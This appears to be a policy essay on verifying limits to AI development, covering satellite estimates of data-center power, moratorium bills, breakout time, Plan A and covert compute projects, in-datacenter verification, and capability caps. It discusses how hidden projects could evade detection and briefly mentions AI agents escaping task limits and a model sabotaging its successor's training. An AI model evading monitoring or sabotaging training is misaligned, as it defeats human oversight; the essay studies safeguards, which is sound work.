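Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat indicates how much electricity they can use. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite picture, measure its fans and count the units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then applies a formula:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity of one cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

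IT power is the electricity available to chips, servers and networks. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity calculated from the water flow in a permit.

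Epoch AI's estimates came to between 77 and 118 percent of other figures, such as those based on the number of chips, where these were available. This was a somewhat easy test, because Epoch AI had already adjusted the model using the same figures. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though equipment specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two. Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause a larger error. At Fairwater, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was clearly too much.

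Permits help catch such mistakes. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators. Builders usually install enough to run the whole site, though less often at the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI had six estimates for Abilene, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, before it settled on 147.

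The Federation of American Scientists studied two sites in detail. For the first Colossus data center, Epoch AI's method gave power estimates from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, pictures of the site were more reliable than the announcement by the builder, Khazna. The company said on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from April 3 showed unfinished foundations.

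Overhead pictures have also helped to enforce a limit. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from a chartered plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October 2025 showed 12. However, the residents already knew where to look, and xAI wanted to keep its permits.

Even an accurate power figure leaves a data center's computing capacity uncertain, because capacity per megawatt varies between sites. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while the Abilene site has about 1,240. A ban on all new construction avoids this problem, since inspectors only have to establish that someone is building a data center.

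### Sites that outsiders would miss

Satellite images can't show whether a data center trains models or runs them for customers. The Federation of American Scientists found that satellites are much better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, where the only visible change is often in the parked vehicles. The identity of the company renting the chips may also be secret.

Even during construction, the clearest signs that a building is an AI data center appear late. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. In the Federation's list of eight construction stages, cooling and substations appear in the seventh, just before commissioning. Analysts can see cleared land much earlier, but often they know its purpose only because the builder has announced a project or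 applied for a permit.

A covert builder would do neither, or would lie, so detection could take longer than four months. American analysts took about two years to find the Krasnoyarsk radar.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably missing because Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and started with the United States, not because the sites are hidden. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and that some Amazon buildings with room for tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside.

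Estimates of how large a hidden site could be are mostly guesswork. Public researchers might overlook a site of roughly 100 megawatts, which could hold the equivalent of 80,000 to 120,000 H100s and complete 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, and informants, so they should be able to detect smaller sites. But a violator could get similar computing power by linking several small sites, such as the 20 sites of about 6 megawatts each in Scher and Thiergart's example.

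An underground data center would still need power and a way to release its heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can pick out heat sources 3.5 meters across, which might help to find one. It would probably help less with a data center hidden in a working steel mill, which already gives off heat and has a substation. Smaller data centers inside existing industrial buildings may show none of the usual features of a data center, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

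### The November ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

Opponents of the projects mostly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. AFP's *US House targets data centers as midterm backlash grows* (2026) also reports complaints about noise and tax breaks for wealthy companies. A builder could resolve all of these complaints, and the site could still be used to train a dangerous model as easily as any other.

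The two aims can conflict. The GRID Act, which senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) proposed in February 2026, would protect households from higher bills by making data centers supply their own power, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A builder with its own power plant doesn't have to wait years for a grid connection, so a rule that protects households from higher bills could also shorten the warning.

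### The moratorium bills

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25, 2026. His office described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill would ban starting or continuing construction of AI data centers and upgrading existing ones.

The bill defines an AI data center in two ways. The first definition covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and that either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling. The second covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size. The second definition includes smaller sites that the first would miss, but it would be harder to check, and the bill doesn't say how much computing counts as "at scale".

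The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly ended it. One condition is that the government must approve AI products before release. Others concern job losses, sharing AI's profits, electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union labor. The moratorium would therefore continue even after the safety problem was solved if Congress had not agreed on how to share the profits.

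Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a companion bill in the House. On November 17, House Democrats and members-elect gathered outside the Capitol to demand its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Hawley had called for a moratorium the previous week and urged Republicans to act before they lost their Senate majority.

Neither chamber had passed the bill by then, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could veto the bill.

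States have moved faster. Governor Hochul has imposed a statewide moratorium in New York, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a similar bill, but only because it did not exempt one already approved project.

Campaigners at CASSE, an organization that opposes unlimited economic growth, have drafted a Limits to AI Act that they say goes further than the Sanders bill. In Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), Kirsten Stade argues for it by citing recent incidents in which AI agents escaped the limits of their tasks, as well as data centers' energy and water use, air pollution and noise. The draft thus brings together people who fear losing control of AI and people who object to its growth for other reasons.

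### A limit in gigawatts

Albert Wenger, an American venture capitalist, wants the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build, though he doesn't propose a number. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, he argues that AI self-improvement will require enormous amounts of new capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it considerably.

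Wenger bases his verification plan on nuclear inspections. Each country would declare its sites of a gigawatt or more, account for its chips and admit inspectors, sometimes at short notice. He thinks such sites are easier to find than enrichment plants because satellites can detect their size and heat. He also expects AI companies to gain from a slowdown, since each is spending heavily to keep up with the others while customers are years behind in using what current models can do. He admits that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall.

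The plan has the advantage of measuring data centers by their power, which outsiders can estimate. But a gigawatt is far too high a threshold for declarations. A 100-megawatt site is enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month, so a country could build ten of them without declaring any. They would have to be detected through the accounting for chips.

A limit in gigawatts also allows more computation as chips improve. If computation per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, owners who replace their chips could double their computing power in about a year and a half without using more electricity. The Sanders bill avoids this by also banning upgrades.

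### Harmless computing under a ban

Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, writes in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that AI made up about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025. The rest included online banking, shopping and video. The physical test in the Sanders bill would spare many ordinary sites, but Purser points out that some business and cloud data centers also exceed 20 megawatts and have racks that draw 20 kilowatts, so the bill would stop their construction too.

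Companies rarely publish how they divide their AI chips between training and inference, but a rough calculation suggests that one training run needs only a small share of the total. The 96 sites Epoch AI lists have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. With 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could do about 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take less than half a percent of that. A run a hundred times larger would take between a fifth and a third.

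Developers use a lot of the remaining capacity for experiments rather than for harmless services. Still, a ban on construction would mostly block capacity that no single dangerous run would need. People could keep using existing services, but growing demand would raise prices or lengthen waits.

A ban would also block data centers that nobody plans to use for training. An exemption for those that only run models would be hard to enforce, because it would depend on what the chips were computing.

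### Oversight and relocation

Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a pause works only alongside data gathering and transparency that let the public hold companies accountable. Purser raises a related objection, asking what Congress would do with the time a pause gave it. Purser would rather fund a government institute with the power to test leading models.

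The Sanders bill partly addresses them. It requires quarterly public reports on every AI data center and lets the Energy Department inspect sites and issue subpoenas. It also makes government review of AI products a condition for ending the ban. But the reports would cover water, energy, noise, wages and subsidies, and would not include the number of chips or the training runs. They would be much more useful for tracking local effects, such as water use, than for regulating dangerous models.

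Purser's main objection is that builders would go elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but companies kept building elsewhere in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions to sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The fifth-largest AI data center on Epoch AI's list is now in Johor Bahru, across the strait from Singapore. Customers would hardly notice the distance. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a model takes far longer to process a request than the data take to cross the world.

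Supporters of a national ban accept this argument about local bans. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, and concludes that the federal government should act.

The Sanders bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, to stop builders from moving abroad. Purser replies that other governments would have to accept American priorities on issues like union labor to get the chips, and that long export bans encourage countries like China to develop their own.

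The export ban could work for a few years, while American allies control most of the supply chain. It would be more persuasive abroad if its conditions concerned only safety. Without the export ban, a national ban on construction might even reduce advance warning of new data centers, because new sites would appear in countries that publish fewer permits, where Epoch AI has less information.

### The sites that already exist

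Even a worldwide construction ban that was fully obeyed would give no warning of dangerous training in existing data centers. Colossus 2 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under three days. Its owner could switch the chips from serving customers to training without any new construction for satellites to detect. With the same detection and response times as before, the margin would be about −10 months.

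This gap widens the longer governments wait. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A ban then would have left the largest site with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, which would need about five weeks for the same run.

A ban now would still limit the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI expects Fairwater and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana to each reach the equivalent of 5 million H100s once complete. The Sanders bill would halt unfinished projects as well as new ones. If Colossus 2 remained the largest site, a year of training there would provide about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, while a year at either Fairwater or Hyperion could provide 4.5 times as much.

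If better training methods cut the computation needed threefold a year, they would make up for that difference in about 16 months, or in about 8 months if they cut it tenfold a year. Developers could also make it up sooner by training one model across several existing sites.

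## Choosing the limit by breakout time

Limits on training runs, chips and buildings are based on quantities that officials can count, and the amount of warning governments get depends on those quantities. Two proposals published in 2026 instead begin with how much warning governments should have and set limits to provide it. One would require destroying some existing models, while the other would allow the world's stock of AI chips to keep growing.

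### A limit two to three years short of danger

An essay posted in September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, proposes a limit on AI modeled on the Iran deal, which kept Iran about a year from a bomb. Its author thinks governments should look for the most capable AI from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need a long time to reach a dangerous one, not the most capable AI that is still harmless. The author considers an AI dangerous if it can do AI research and improve itself without human help, or if it can help people carry out biological attacks.

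These two levels differ because existing models help researchers build the next ones. According to the essay, getting from 80 to 100 percent of the way to danger will therefore take less time than getting from 60 to 80. Suppose a violator needs 12 months to go from 60 to 80 percent and 8 months for the rest. A limit at 60 percent then gives 20 months of breakout time, and a limit at 80 percent gives 8. If governments take 4 months to notice and 6 to respond, as in the earlier chip example, they have 10 months to spare with the lower limit. With the higher limit they act 2 months too late, even though a model at 80 percent might be safe to use.

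The essay recommends an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the actual time is at least one year. Its author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. In both cases the estimate is three times too long. The same error would turn an estimate of two years into eight months, which is below the one-year minimum, so by the essay's own reasoning only an estimate of three years is safe.

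In September, the author believed that developers were only one to two years from AI that could improve itself unaided, so a pause would have to begin by reversing some of the progress already made. The essay suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, which would also slow competitors who train on these models' outputs. But a violator could still start from the best downloadable model, which the essay puts just six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding that gap to the author's forecast gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, which may or may not reach the target. This estimate also assumes that governments could confirm the deletion, which Barnett considers an unsolved problem.

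Governments could make up the shortfall by allowing fewer chips. In the essay's example, a pause that permits GPT-6 and N chips per owner might give the same warning as one that permits an older model, Fable 5.0, and 2N chips. If research time is proportional to the work left and inversely proportional to the number of chips, as with centrifuges, the warnings are equal only if the older model leaves a violator twice as much work. If doubling the chips makes research only 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers can't think any faster, the older model needs to leave only 1.4 times as much. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Still, the trade would let governments choose who bears the burden, since fewer chips mean slower or more expensive service for everyone, while an older model means worse answers but more of them.

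The essay proposes tightening the limits after a leak. If somebody published a method that made AI 20 percent more efficient, the overseeing authority would consider destroying the best permitted model and going back to its predecessor. If somebody released a model above the permitted level, the authority would lower the number of chips each owner may hold, because nobody could recall the model.

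Cutting chips seems the better response in both cases. On the proportional assumption, about 17 percent fewer chips would offset a 20 percent gain in efficiency, and inspectors can count chips. The rule about destroying models also discourages companies from reporting leaks, because a company that reported one could lose its best product.

### Whether anyone can estimate the time

The essay gives no formula for AI breakout time like the one for uranium. Its figure of two to three years is a judgment, and its author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary.

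Breakout speeds up near the end for both uranium and AI, but uranium is easier to predict because physicists know the curve. The essay instead attributes this predictability to each pound taking the same amount of work, which Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium showed to be wrong.

By the estimates of algorithmic efficiency, a hundredfold margin lasts anywhere from 1.1 to 4.2 years. That range gives some idea of how wrong a guess about AI could be, and the essay's safety factor of three would not quite cover it. The hundredfold margin is also a guess, because nobody has trained the dangerous model.

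Downloadable models trail the leading models by six to eight months, which is roughly how long other developers take to repeat what a leader has done. This lag is the closest thing to a measurement of breakout time. Breakout across a similar gap in capability should take longer, because the violator would have no stronger model to learn from.

Governments could get better evidence from a rehearsal. They could give a skilled team a permitted model and a fixed number of chips, then time how long the team took to reproduce a harmless ability that only newer models have. The result would go out of date quickly and couldn't show how far away the danger is, but it would replace one person's impression with a number that others could check.

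Until somebody does this, breakout time is more useful for comparing limits than for setting one. Officials can be fairly sure that halving a violator's chips lengthens breakout time, but they can't tell whether it goes from eight months to twelve or from two years to four.

### Keeping a hidden project behind

*AI 2040*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a plan called Plan A, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the July launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

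*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan's text, describes how the deal would work. Inspectors from both countries would watch the chip factories, trace existing chips through sales records and have nearly all of them moved to data centers that the other side could audit. Companies would keep training better models there, under a limit that the two governments would raise together.

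The authors would let declared computing capacity grow, even though they want to slow AI down, because a hidden project can copy a published method but not a chip. They want almost all AI research published so that outsiders can judge whether it is safe, so they would rather get progress from more chips than from better methods. Extra chips would also let developers use safer techniques that need more computation, such as keeping a model's reasoning in readable text that monitors can follow.

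Openness would still help a violator. One of the plan's authors personally estimates that a covert project could use about 38 percent of the world's AI progress if all research were public, 24 percent if auditors released only filtered reports, and 7 percent under strict secrecy. By the same author's estimates, the public would get about 90, 40 and 0 percent of the information relevant to safety decisions in those three cases.

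The group's analysis of covert projects assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both the diversion and the American enforcement are competent. It estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is roughly 0.5 percent. In the branch of the scenario that follows a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research, so

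$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5}{500{,}000} = 200$$

research chips stand against each hidden one.

Half a million chips running at 40 percent of peak speed could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in six days and one the size of Grok 4's in a month. The plan therefore can't stop a violator from training large models and relies on the violator's research being slow. Alexander, who puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent, says the group estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

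A check much cruder than the group's own analysis shows what that decade depends on. Suppose the declared research chips could have produced superintelligence in about a year, as in the scenario without a deal. A project with a 200th of the chips could work at the same pace once its methods were 200 times as efficient. The formula for how long a fixed limit lasts, ln(M)/ln(g), gives the time needed to reach that efficiency.

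| Hidden share of chips | H100-equivalents | Research chips per hidden chip | Years to make up the gap at 3× a year | At 10× a year | Yearly gain that would take ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low estimate) | 200,000 | 500 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.9× |
| 0.25% (scenario) | 500,000 | 200 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.7× |
| 0.5% (middle estimate) | 1,000,000 | 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.6× |
| 1.5% (Alexander) | 3,000,000 | 33 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.4× |

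By this estimate, the number of hidden chips matters less than how fast methods improve. If methods improve 3× a year, hiding six times as many chips shortens the warning by about a year and a half. To get a decade of warning, governments would have to keep the improvements that reach a hidden project below 2× a year, even if the project were very small. Almost every published estimate of the rate of improvement is higher than that.

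The comparison also makes the plan look better than it is, because no single developer would have had all 100 million research chips. If the leader had a fifth of them, the ratio for the scenario's hidden project would be only 40 to 1.

Other considerations favor Plan A. It includes rules to slow research on better methods, and some improvements would be hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks or techniques that work only in very large runs. Hidden chips would also wear out, with no legal way to replace them.

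Running 500,000 H100-equivalents would also take a lot of electricity, 400 to 630 megawatts at the density of the Indiana and Texas sites that Epoch AI measured. Two more years of improvement at the recent rate would cut that to between 160 and 250 megawatts, which a violator would probably have to split among several sites. One author thinks inspectors would very likely find a project that large, but is less confident of this than for the end of the 2030s, when the scenario has reliable lie detectors and better monitoring. Allowing for all this, the group member who made the estimates of openness sees around a 20 percent chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force its members to act.

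Critics who would rather dismantle the chip supply dispute whether growth protects anyone. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips gives little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of declared chips, but it might be the most powerful cluster anywhere if the world had scrapped its chips. Even then, a hidden AI would have to build factories and robots from scratch, where satellites could see them, whereas Plan A would already have filled the world with both.

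In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one commenter preferred limiting chips while letting methods improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The group replied that this variant is competitive with its published plan, and members have also acknowledged that it might be easier to enforce. Another commenter wanted to stop researchers from sharing advances at all. The group was reluctant, partly because secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A third participant pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

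### When the agreement itself fails

The authors worry more about the deal collapsing than about a covert project because they think a collapse is much more likely, though they expect it to turn out slightly better than a successful covert project. They put the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 percent, or roughly 7 percent a year if the risk is constant.

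Alexander's main precedent is START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Together they lasted a few decades before New START was suspended in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and expired in 2026. Because an AI pause might not last either, Alexander wants the signatories to finish their safety research within a decade or two and not to treat the pause as permanent.

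If the deal collapsed, there would be little warning, because the declared chips would already be running. A country with 50 million of them, if it could link them all, could repeat Grok 4's training run in seven hours and complete one twenty times larger in six days. No inspection system could produce a response that fast. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticized Plan A for piling up "dry tinder". The plan also lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so more developers would be ready to race than before the deal.

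The authors call their remedy mutually assured compute destruction. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. The United States couldn't defend the Mongolian sites, so if the deal failed it would destroy the equipment before leaving to keep China from taking it, and China would do the same in Canada. Each country would be left with a smaller reserve of computing power, agreed in advance and roughly proportional to what it had before the deal.

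The sites would be close to the rival so that the owner has the best reason to destroy the chips. If the sites were farther away, the two countries might fight over them, one might manage to keep its chips, or neither might bother to destroy anything.

If the scheme worked, it would restore a lot of warning time. With a reserve of one million chips (an invented figure), the larger training run would take almost ten months instead of six days. Detection and response take about that long in the chip example, so the margin would be close to zero instead of far below it.

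But Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. A government that expected the deal to fail would be tempted to seize the other side's chips before anyone could destroy them, or to finish one last training run. It might also hesitate to destroy its own chips, since 50 million of them would cost $1.25 trillion at the H100's price of about $25,000.

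The group member who gave the 20 percent figure also thinks a ten-year slowdown that follows the plan well has a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50 percent for ten years of blunt compute caps and 20 percent for no slowdown. The 95 percent figure assumes that the deal lasts. The group estimates the chance of that at about 50 percent, so the figure is a poor guide to the plan's prospects when the deal is signed.

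### Monitoring that engineers are still building

Both governments would need equipment that shows what the declared chips are doing. Alexander says it could be ready in one to two years, which is soon enough for a deal in 2029 but leaves little time for delays.

The work is at an early stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, an August 2026 Time article, described the builders as a small group of engineers (Perrigo, 2026). Amodo, a hardware engineering firm involved in the work, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. A rack usually holds a few dozen chips, while the Colossus 2 data center has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

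Amodo's method is recomputation. A device on the network cables records what goes into and out of the chips, and a trusted machine later repeats a random sample of the work to see whether the results match. A small sample can be enough. If a data center lied about 1 percent of its work, and inspectors repeated 300 pieces chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one lie would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

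This works only if no traffic bypasses the recorder and nobody has tampered with the trusted machine. Amodo is still developing several of the parts, including the recorders, the analysis of power use and a way to wipe a chip's memory so that nothing can be hidden there. It recommends using the equipment alongside spying, whistleblowers and ordinary audits. The equipment attaches to existing data centers, so governments wouldn't have to wait years for chips with built-in meters to replace the old ones.

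In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Their request suggests that these tools do not yet exist.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that politics is the real obstacle. It reports the skeptics' view that countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets, and that the United States would have to keep racing if it couldn't be sure China had slowed down. The title's "ready" seems too strong for a pilot on one rack. But if governments wanted a deal badly enough, they could begin with the cruder methods and accept some leaks.

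### Evidence and consent

Even perfect monitoring would only produce evidence, and someone would have to act on it. The covert-project estimate describes what China could hide without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. American officials might have plenty of ambiguous evidence and still not act, as Iklé warned in 1961. Accusing the other side would also risk the collapse the authors fear most.

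Some defenders of a slowdown expect little cheating, because governments frightened enough to sign would be afraid to build dangerous AI themselves. The counterargument is that a frightened government would agree to a lower limit but have the same reason to go slightly over it, since an AI slightly stronger than its rival's would still be an advantage.

Friedman thinks the plan wrongly assumes that governments would accept whatever inspectors could monitor. It treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites for data centers, though both would be taking on a military target for others' benefit. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all control parts of the chip supply, and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to the technology. Friedman says the scenario's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" simply assumes these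 conflicts won't arise.

The scenario assumes that the United States makes good decisions but that other countries behave as they really would. The group thinks China would agree because it shares some of the same worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. That is plausible as long as China is behind. The group has less to offer smaller countries: a share of the data centers, of access to the AIs and of the wealth they create. Mongolia might accept that, although nobody seems to have asked its government.

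The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with other actual plans for handling superintelligence. It says most of those plans prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed scenario in which they succeed. The request is fair, and many of the objections to Plan A were possible only because it is so detailed. The comparison helps in choosing between plans, but the best available plan can still have no realistic chance of being signed.

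Timing may be the hardest part. One author expects political support to grow as AI disrupts more of ordinary life, which is a reason to wait. But the author also says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to automate AI research, because a violator would then be hiding capable AI researchers along with the chips. In the scenario, the deal takes effect about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and the author would prefer it to begin well before that.

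## Limits on compute use and on capability

Outsiders can count a company's chips and photograph its data centers, but they can't see how its researchers use them. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would therefore put inspectors inside AI companies. Some would limit how a company may use the chips it already has, and others would limit how capable its models may become.

The leaders of the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace of AI development on the same Saturday in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but they did not settle how slow it should be.

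### Rationing a company's chips

A week after the July letter from AI company employees, the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes rules that the United States could impose on its own companies without waiting for China. The simplest rule is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their chips only to run existing models for customers.

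A longer-lasting version would make each company use at least 70 percent of its computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. In the chain from chips to behavior, this rule falls between the data center and the training run.

Companies could cheat on both shares. A company could act as its own customer through an outside firm, which would generate training data on the company's chips and send it back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable, and a regulator could seldom tell it apart from capability research. Publication partly solves this, because a company that did capability research in its safety share would pay the full cost and give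 the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful, so the group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the rules worked.

For a company with as many chips as Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a 5 percent share is the equivalent of 55,000 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take almost nine months on that share, compared with 13 days on the whole site. But the share grows as the company adds chips. If the company doubled its chips every seven months, as the largest single site has done, 5 percent of them would match all of today's Colossus 2 in two and a half years.

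A company that broke the rule would already have all its chips running, so governments would have about 13 days to stop a run of that size. Ten months for detection and response would be far too slow. But auditors who work inside the company might notice in 3 days, and the US government might need only 5 more to stop the company under its own laws (both figures are invented), which would leave a margin of 5 days. A rule this late in the chain therefore suits domestic regulation better than a treaty between rivals.

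### Where the extra time falls

The AI Futures Project modeled these shares, assuming they would start once AI could fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The project also assumed that the published safety research would help capability work as much as another 5 percent of the computing would. It found that the shares slow progress, but mostly at relatively low levels of capability.

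For example, suppose that three successive stages of AI progress would take 12 months, 4 months and 1 month at full speed, and that the rule makes research three times slower throughout. The stages then take 36, 12 and 3 months. Of the 34 months gained, 24 come in the first stage and only 2 in the last. The group would much rather gain most of the time in the last stage, because that stage is the most dangerous and the AI systems available by then could do more of the safety research.

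Another of the group's options does better on this point. It would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. A fixed delay holds companies back more when models improve quickly. If models gain 10 points a year on some test, a nine-month-old model is 7.5 points behind the newest, but if they gain 40 points a year, it is 30 behind. In the group's modeling, this rule allows faster progress than the shares at low capability and slower progress at high capability.

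The delay would also give people time to catch a model that might sabotage the training of its successor. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development lose little by agreeing to the rule, since it would have little effect if they are right.

Enforcement would be difficult because auditors would have to decide which of a model's many tasks count as AI research, though the group thinks auditors could learn to do this. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much weaker version of the proposal. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, it now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, about a twentieth of the proposed delay.

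### A monthly allowance of risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

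The group gets 1 percent from a scenario with three leading companies and a total risk of around 40 percent, down from 75 percent at full speed. If the risks are independent and the dangerous period lasts 18 months, the total is

$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 42\%$$

But a slowdown makes the period longer. If it added a year, the same monthly limit would permit a total risk of about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly limit of just under 0.6 percent.

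Unlike a limit on computing, a limit on risk would reward companies for using safer but less efficient methods, or for withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But it depends on risk estimates that nobody yet knows how to make well. The group admits that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing would be harder to abuse, because they apply to every company equally.

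### OpenAI's yardstick

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for continuing to build smarter AI within those limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable.

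Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a way to measure capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually longest part of training. If a model gave probability p_i to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens its loss L and its perplexity are

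$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. At 80 percent, these would be 0.22 and 1.25. Lower values are better for both measures. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems.

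Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to train a model below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Such a limit has a large advantage over a limit on training compute, because a more efficient training method would not let a developer build a more capable model within it. A loss of 0.76 means the same predictive ability whether the run took 10^24 FLOP or 10^27. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that makes this case for preferring perplexity to compute. Most other capability tests need a finished model, but developers can forecast the loss from smaller runs and check it during training, so they could stop before crossing the limit.

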